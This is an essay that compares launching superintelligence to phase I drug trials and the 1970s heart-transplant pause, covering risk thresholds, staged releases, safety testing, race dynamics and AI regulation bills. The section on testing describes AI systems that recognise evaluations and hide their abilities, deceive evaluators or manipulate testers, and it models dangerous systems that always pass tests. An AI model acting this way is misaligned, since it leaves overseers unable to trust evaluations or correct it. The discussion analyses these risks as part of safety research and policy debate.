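Unlike most phase I patients, humanity may still have other treatments to try. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the sick very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity holds back from building superintelligence. They point to ordinary biomedical research, including gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and to narrow AI that could speed it up. They also suggest brain preservation, storing a person's brain after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

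They say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But they think "now or never" is a false choice, because a rushed launch would kill the people who hoped to benefit, and the benefits would be lost too.

But these treatments may come too late for people who are now dying. A patient with six months left can't wait for a cancer vaccine to go through three phases of trials. Bostrom doubts that even AI systems close to AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need extensive trials and then time to reach the whole world.

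Superintelligence might face some of the same delays. Bostrom's basic model assumes that the risk of dying falls as soon as a launch succeeds, but someone would still have to make the cures and get them to patients. If that took two years, only about one in seven patients who now have a year left on average would live to receive them. Even after a quick launch, cures might therefore come too late for many of the people whose situation seems to justify it most.

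Ordinary medicine can also make waiting less deadly for everyone else. If it halved the yearly chance of death for the person with 40 years left, the threshold would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would grow from nine years to 15. Bostrom gives a more dramatic example, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to live through a 50-year wait, and about as many would die during it as would die now in a wait of less than ten years. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

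Brain preservation would change the calculation much only if it were likely to work. A patient with a year left should want an immediate launch if the risk is no higher than 90%. This limit falls to 89% if she thinks preservation has a 10% chance of eventually bringing her back. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the limit falls to 48%, the same as for someone with ten years left. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so the chance is unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares say preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would, but this depends on their belief that such a system would almost certainly kill everyone.

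### When surgeons stopped transplanting hearts

Heart surgeons once had to decide whether to keep performing an operation that killed most of their patients. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967, and his patient lived for 18 days. Stolf (2017), in *History of Heart Transplantation*, counts 102 transplants at 52 centres by the end of 1968.

Surgeons knew how to attach a new heart, but they couldn't reliably stop the patient's immune system from rejecting it. Columbia University's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* (2017) reports 104 transplants in 1968, with only 10 survivors. A group in Texas did somewhat better, but only 27% of its 26 patients were alive after two years. The group stopped planned transplants after about two years, according to Dandel's *Transplantation versus Long-Term Left- or Bi-Ventricular Assist Device Implantation*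 (2022).

*Heart Transplant* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1970 the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium on heart transplants, and most major centres abandoned their programmes. According to Stolf, there were 50 transplants in 1969, fewer than 20 in 1970 and 10 in 1971. Only about four centres continued, in Cape Town, Paris, Stanford and Richmond, Virginia.

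These centres, especially Stanford, worked on rejection. In the early 1970s Philip Caves, a surgeon at Stanford, introduced an instrument that took tiny samples of heart muscle through a vein, so doctors could detect rejection before the heart began to fail. The larger advance was the drug ciclosporin, which is made from a soil fungus and restrains the immune cells that attack a transplant. Stanford began using it in heart patients in 1980, and the FDA approved it in 1983. Other hospitals then resumed heart transplants.

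The early Stanford results come from *Cardiac transplantation in man. Review of first three years' experience* (Clark, Schroeder and colleagues) and *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* (Hunt, Rider and colleagues, 1976). The current US figure comes from Stanford Health Care's *Doctor Stories*.

| Heart transplant patients | Alive after one year |
|---|---|
| Stanford, 1968 to January 1971 (29 patients) | 37% |
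| Stanford, 1968 to August 1976 (109 patients) | 52% |
| After the introduction of ciclosporin | over 80% |
| United States, recent figures | 92% |

Waiting helped later patients but did little for people who needed a heart in the 1970s. Hunt and colleagues report that no donor heart became available for 40 of the patients Stanford selected for transplants, and 38 of those 40 died in less than six months. Comparing them with transplant recipients exaggerates the benefit of surgery, because patients who died within days were more likely to be in the group that never got a heart. Even so, very few candidates could have waited ten years for ciclosporin.

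Nobody counted the people who died because of the pause. Funk's *Epidemiology of End-Stage Heart Disease* describes an estimate that about 16,500 Americans a year might have been candidates for a replacement heart. The estimate is based on 35 deaths over five years in one Minnesota county. Most of these candidates would have died even without a pause, since the supply of donor hearts later limited American surgeons to about 2,000 transplants a year. If surgeons had performed that many in the 1970s and matched Stanford's results, roughly 1,000 patients a year would have lived at least another year. The real number would probably have been much lower, because few hospitals had Stanford's skill.

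Some patients who didn't wait gained a great deal. Of ten people who received hearts in Cape Town between 1967 and 1974, four lived for more than 18 months and one for more than 23 years, according to *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*.

The pause was probably right for most hospitals, whose patients had little chance with surgeons who couldn't control rejection. But the operation became safer because a few teams kept operating and studying their patients while other researchers developed a better drug. A pause in AI would likewise reduce the risk only if safety research continued during it, which is what k measures in the launch rule.

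Heart surgeons could also choose when to treat each patient, operating at once on one who was about to die and advising a healthier one to wait for better methods. The developers of a superintelligence would not have this option, because a launch would come at the same time for the dying and the healthy.

### What AI leaders have said about death

If people hurry when death is near, AI leaders might be rushing to save themselves or people they love, though there is little public evidence of this.

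*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a podcast interview in which Amodei spoke about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, the cure rate was about 95%. Amodei said this taught him the urgency of solving such problems, and he sees AI as the way to solve problems in biology that are beyond human scale.

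Amodei's father was in much the same position as a heart patient in the 1970s for whom a better treatment came a few years too late. The experience clearly matters to how Amodei thinks about AI, but he didn't say what risk of catastrophe he would accept to spare other families the same loss. In the same interview, he warned that the risks of AI were getting closer, and he supports regulation.

A remark by Elon Musk is weaker evidence. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk expected AI to be good for humanity but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be. In that case, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He was talking about witnessing the arrival of superior AI and did not mention using it to live longer.

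Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people who favour speed will say, more quietly, that they want immortality for themselves. They name nobody, so readers can't tell how common this motive is or whether anyone who has it could influence a launch. Bostrom also mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AGI sooner, and any of these could make a leader hurry even if they never think about dying.

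## Small tested steps against a single launch

A patient in a phase I trial rarely takes a dose far above anything tried before. Researchers start by giving a few people a low dose, watch how they respond, and stop raising the dose when too many react badly. A launch that risks extinction can't be tried on a small group first. This difference matters even if Bostrom is right that living people could gain enormously from a successful launch.

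### Three patients at a time

About 74% of recent cancer trials that raised the dose in steps used the 3 + 3 design, according to Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*. Three patients receive a low dose, and researchers watch for serious reactions, meaning side effects bad enough to interfere with normal life and need treatment. The next step depends on how many patients have one:

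- If none of the three does, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The dose then rises only if none of these three has a serious reaction.
- If two or more do, whether among the first three or among all six, escalation stops.

Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, write that patients start treatment one at a time, at least a week apart. The first dose is usually far below the highest dose researchers expect to be safe. On a common schedule, the second dose is double the first, and later increases shrink to a third of the previous dose.

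Suppose the true chance of a serious reaction at some dose is p. The chance that the dose rises is then

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients reacts. The second is the chance that exactly one reacts and none of the next three does.

| True rate of serious reactions | Chance that the dose rises | Average number of serious reactions at this dose |
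|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.8 |
| 33% | 43% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 17% | 2.1 |

A dose that half of all patients can't tolerate still passes about one time in six, but at most four patients can have a serious reaction to it before escalation stops (one of the first three and all of the next three). The trial also has to get through the lower doses first. If the true rates of serious reactions at five successive doses were 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% and 50%, the chance of going beyond the fifth would be under 5%.

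Testing a drug on three patients shows very little about how safe it is. If one of them has a serious reaction, Jaki and colleagues calculate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. They advise against the 3 + 3 design, which gives a dose to three patients at a time, because newer statistical methods that combine the results from every dose find the right dose more often. The 3 + 3 design still protects people, because each new dose is only a little higher than the last and only a few patients receive it.

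Heynemann and colleagues point out that this caution may leave many participants with doses too low to work. Early patients give up some chance of benefit so that later ones will be safer. In Bostrom's models, people who die while AGI is delayed make a similar sacrifice.

### When a trial goes wrong

Testing in small steps can fail if researchers treat people too close together or stop watching too soon. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes an example of each. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody for immune diseases and a type of blood cancer. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. All six had multiple organ failure and went into intensive care. Staff had given the infusions a short time apart, and they gave the sixth after the first volunteer had begun to fall ill. Waiting a few hours after the first infusion would probably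 have spared the other five.

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, damaged the liver slowly. In an early study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and researchers at first found no sign of harm to the liver. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

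The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 because of the TGN1412 trial and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. The revision covers giving the drug to one person before the rest of the first group and leaving set intervals between later participants, as *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* explains.

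In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus, which asks companies to compare several doses of a cancer drug and to look for late and milder side effects, partly because a higher dose of a modern drug doesn't always work better. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that could meet these aims.

### A first group of eight billion

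If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to write a better guideline. Giving one person access first wouldn't help either, because it would also endanger people who don't use it.

No one can look up the odds for an AGI launch, as doctors can for phase I trials in the records of thousands of earlier patients. Even if every launch were equally dangerous, it would take about 300 launches without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk per launch was below 1%. Such a record would also be misleading, because survivors would always find that no launch had killed everyone, however dangerous launches were.

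Developers can reply that they also release AI in stages. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, and millions of people use it before the next one appears. Bostrom accepts that there may be a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, and thinks his conclusions would still apply.

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson argued for learning from the models already in use. About 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He thought curiosity should outweigh fear until chatbots did at least a tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and power saws. He also worried that if critics called every rude or mistaken chatbot dangerous, the public would learn to ignore warnings about AI safety.

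Staged releases reveal many faults while the stakes are low. But they work like a dose-escalation trial only if the danger grows gradually enough for people to predict what strong models will do from what weak ones do. A model that is unable to take control from people can't do so whatever its goals are, so its good record is little evidence of how the first model that could take control will behave. In the TGN1412 drug trial, volunteers received a dose that looked tiny but was far too high.

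A phase I trial also limits the number of people exposed. A developer can likewise release a new model to only a few users, but a single superintelligence that escaped could endanger everyone. Releasing in stages therefore protects well against ordinary faults but much less against failures that could cause human extinction.

### Tests that a dangerous system can pass

Developers might instead learn about the risk by testing a system before they launch it. Most of Bostrom's models assume that the people who choose the launch date know the probability of catastrophe, but in his safety-testing model they don't. When AGI first exists in that model, the probability is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%.

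Safety work then lowers the risk, and developers run a test each time it has removed another fifth of what remained. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. After each result, the developers revise their estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. They then decide whether to launch or keep working. The first two tests change the estimated risk as follows:

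| Results | Estimated risk after one test | Estimated risk after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 24% | 13% |
| Failed every test | 64% | 56% |
| Same safety work, but no tests | 40% | 32% |

The tests are informative but far from reliable. A system that started with an 80% risk would pass both 18% of the time, and launching it then would still carry a 51% risk. Bostrom says such tests can identify clearly terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

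In this model, the best plan makes the launch date depend on test results. Developers launch soon after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. Unless the system was very dangerous to begin with, they typically launch within a year or two. Testing improves the expected outcome only slightly, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

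Häggström doubts that present methods could give developers even this much information. His main example is the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. It tested models for skill at cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on their own, and the worst of the four results determined whether OpenAI could release the model. He has three objections:

- No finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
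- A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The results are trustworthy only if developers already know that the model won't deceive them, which makes the procedure circular.
- Testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe. If it is very good at manipulating people, it could manipulate them.

The first objection also applies to drug trials, since no trial can include every kind of patient. Doctors deal with this by watching for side effects after a drug is approved and withdrawing it if necessary. That remedy is available for most faults in an AI model, but not for one that kills everyone.

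Deception is a bigger problem for Bostrom's model. Drug trials have no equivalent, because a drug acts the same way whether or not doctors are watching. Suppose every system that starts with a risk of 50% or more recognises the tests and always passes. After two passes, the estimated risk would be 33%, slightly higher than the 32% with no tests, because only the safer systems ever fail.

### Taking the same risk again

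A heart patient usually accepts the risk of surgery once, but AI companies keep releasing new models. Aaronson's "Faust parameter" originally applied to a single bargain. It is the highest chance of catastrophe a person would accept to learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and he put his own at up to 2%.

Häggström warns against applying that limit to each release separately. If every release carries a 2% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. It first falls below one half at the 35th release, to 49.3%.

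| Risk per release | Releases until survival falls below one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 7 |

To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Several companies releasing several models a year would soon reach 35 releases.

The calculation assumes that surviving one release is no evidence that the next is safe. If there were instead a 2% chance that all models of a certain kind are deadly and a 98% chance that none are, the total risk would stay at 2% no matter how many such models companies released. The truth is probably in between. A release that goes well is some evidence that similar models are safe, but each more capable model adds a new risk.

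Aaronson would take some risk partly because he thinks caution can also do harm. He argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were saving the world but made it more dependent on fossil fuels. He may now accept less risk from AI than he did in 2023. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that since he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, the least he could do was update his views.

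### A rival who won't wait

An AI developer that delays a launch may lose its lead to a competitor, and everyone will then face the risk from the competitor's launch. Surgeons don't have this problem when they postpone an operation, since no rival is waiting to operate on the same patient.

This gives developers their main argument against stopping unilaterally. Häggström quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible" as an example of the view that someone else will build AGI anyway. Some developers also believe the world will be safer if they build it first. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI, and each company became another competitor in the race.

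Häggström replies that an explanation for racing is not an excuse for it. He compares racing to always choosing the selfish move in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he also criticises Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for describing the dangers of AI at length while insisting on pushing ahead. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends with the words "We have no time to lose."

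Both positions are partly right. Suppose two equally advanced developers could each launch now at a 30% risk, or do two years of safety work first and launch at 15%. If only one waits, the other still launches at 30%, so the cautious developer falls behind and the world is no safer. If both wait, the risk is halved.

The race may be easier to stop than a prisoner's dilemma, because the developers would die in a catastrophe too. Let survival be worth 1 to a developer, and let winning the race be worth an extra w. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. A developer that trusts its rival to wait gains by launching now only if

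0.70 · (1 + w) > 0.85 · (1 + w/2)

This is true when w is above about 0.55, so winning must matter more than half as much as staying alive. A developer with a lower w would rather wait if it was sure its rival would wait too.

But that conclusion depends on what the developers believe about the risk. If they think it is 1% now and would be 0.5% after a delay, launching first looks worthwhile once w is above about 0.01. A race is therefore hardest to stop when the developers believe, perhaps wrongly, that the danger is small.

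Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, they could reassure each other by suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. He thinks a broader ban could go wrong in many ways. Some countries might cheat, or the work might move to the least cooperative ones. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, causing a sudden jump in AI when it ended. Strict enforcement might also require a dangerous amount of state power.

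Häggström still wants strict regulation, first in the United States and soon after through binding international agreements, because he doesn't expect companies to stop when asked. He argues that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world, in answer to the objection that China would carry on regardless.

### Who can say no

Several parties can stop a drug trial. In the United States, a company must send the FDA its evidence before anyone takes a new drug, and an ethics committee must approve the plan. The FDA can put the trial on hold at any stage, and the committee can withdraw its approval. The 3 + 3 rules also halt escalation automatically, so nobody has to overrule a hopeful researcher. But these safeguards depend on good judgement. Attarwala notes that British and German regulators had both approved the TGN1412 trial.

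Governments have less power over AI models than over experimental treatments. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. The Commission gained these powers in August 2026, but developers don't need its approval before a release. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment first, but it mostly covers the content they generate.

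The United States has no federal law designed to let the government block a dangerous model. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to create this power, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
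| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to the rules for drugs, because a developer would need permission first. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would instead put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Häggström thinks developers should have to show, before deployment, that the risk is small.

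A check at release might also come too late. If Häggström is right that a model could manipulate the people who test it, the danger begins inside the company. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
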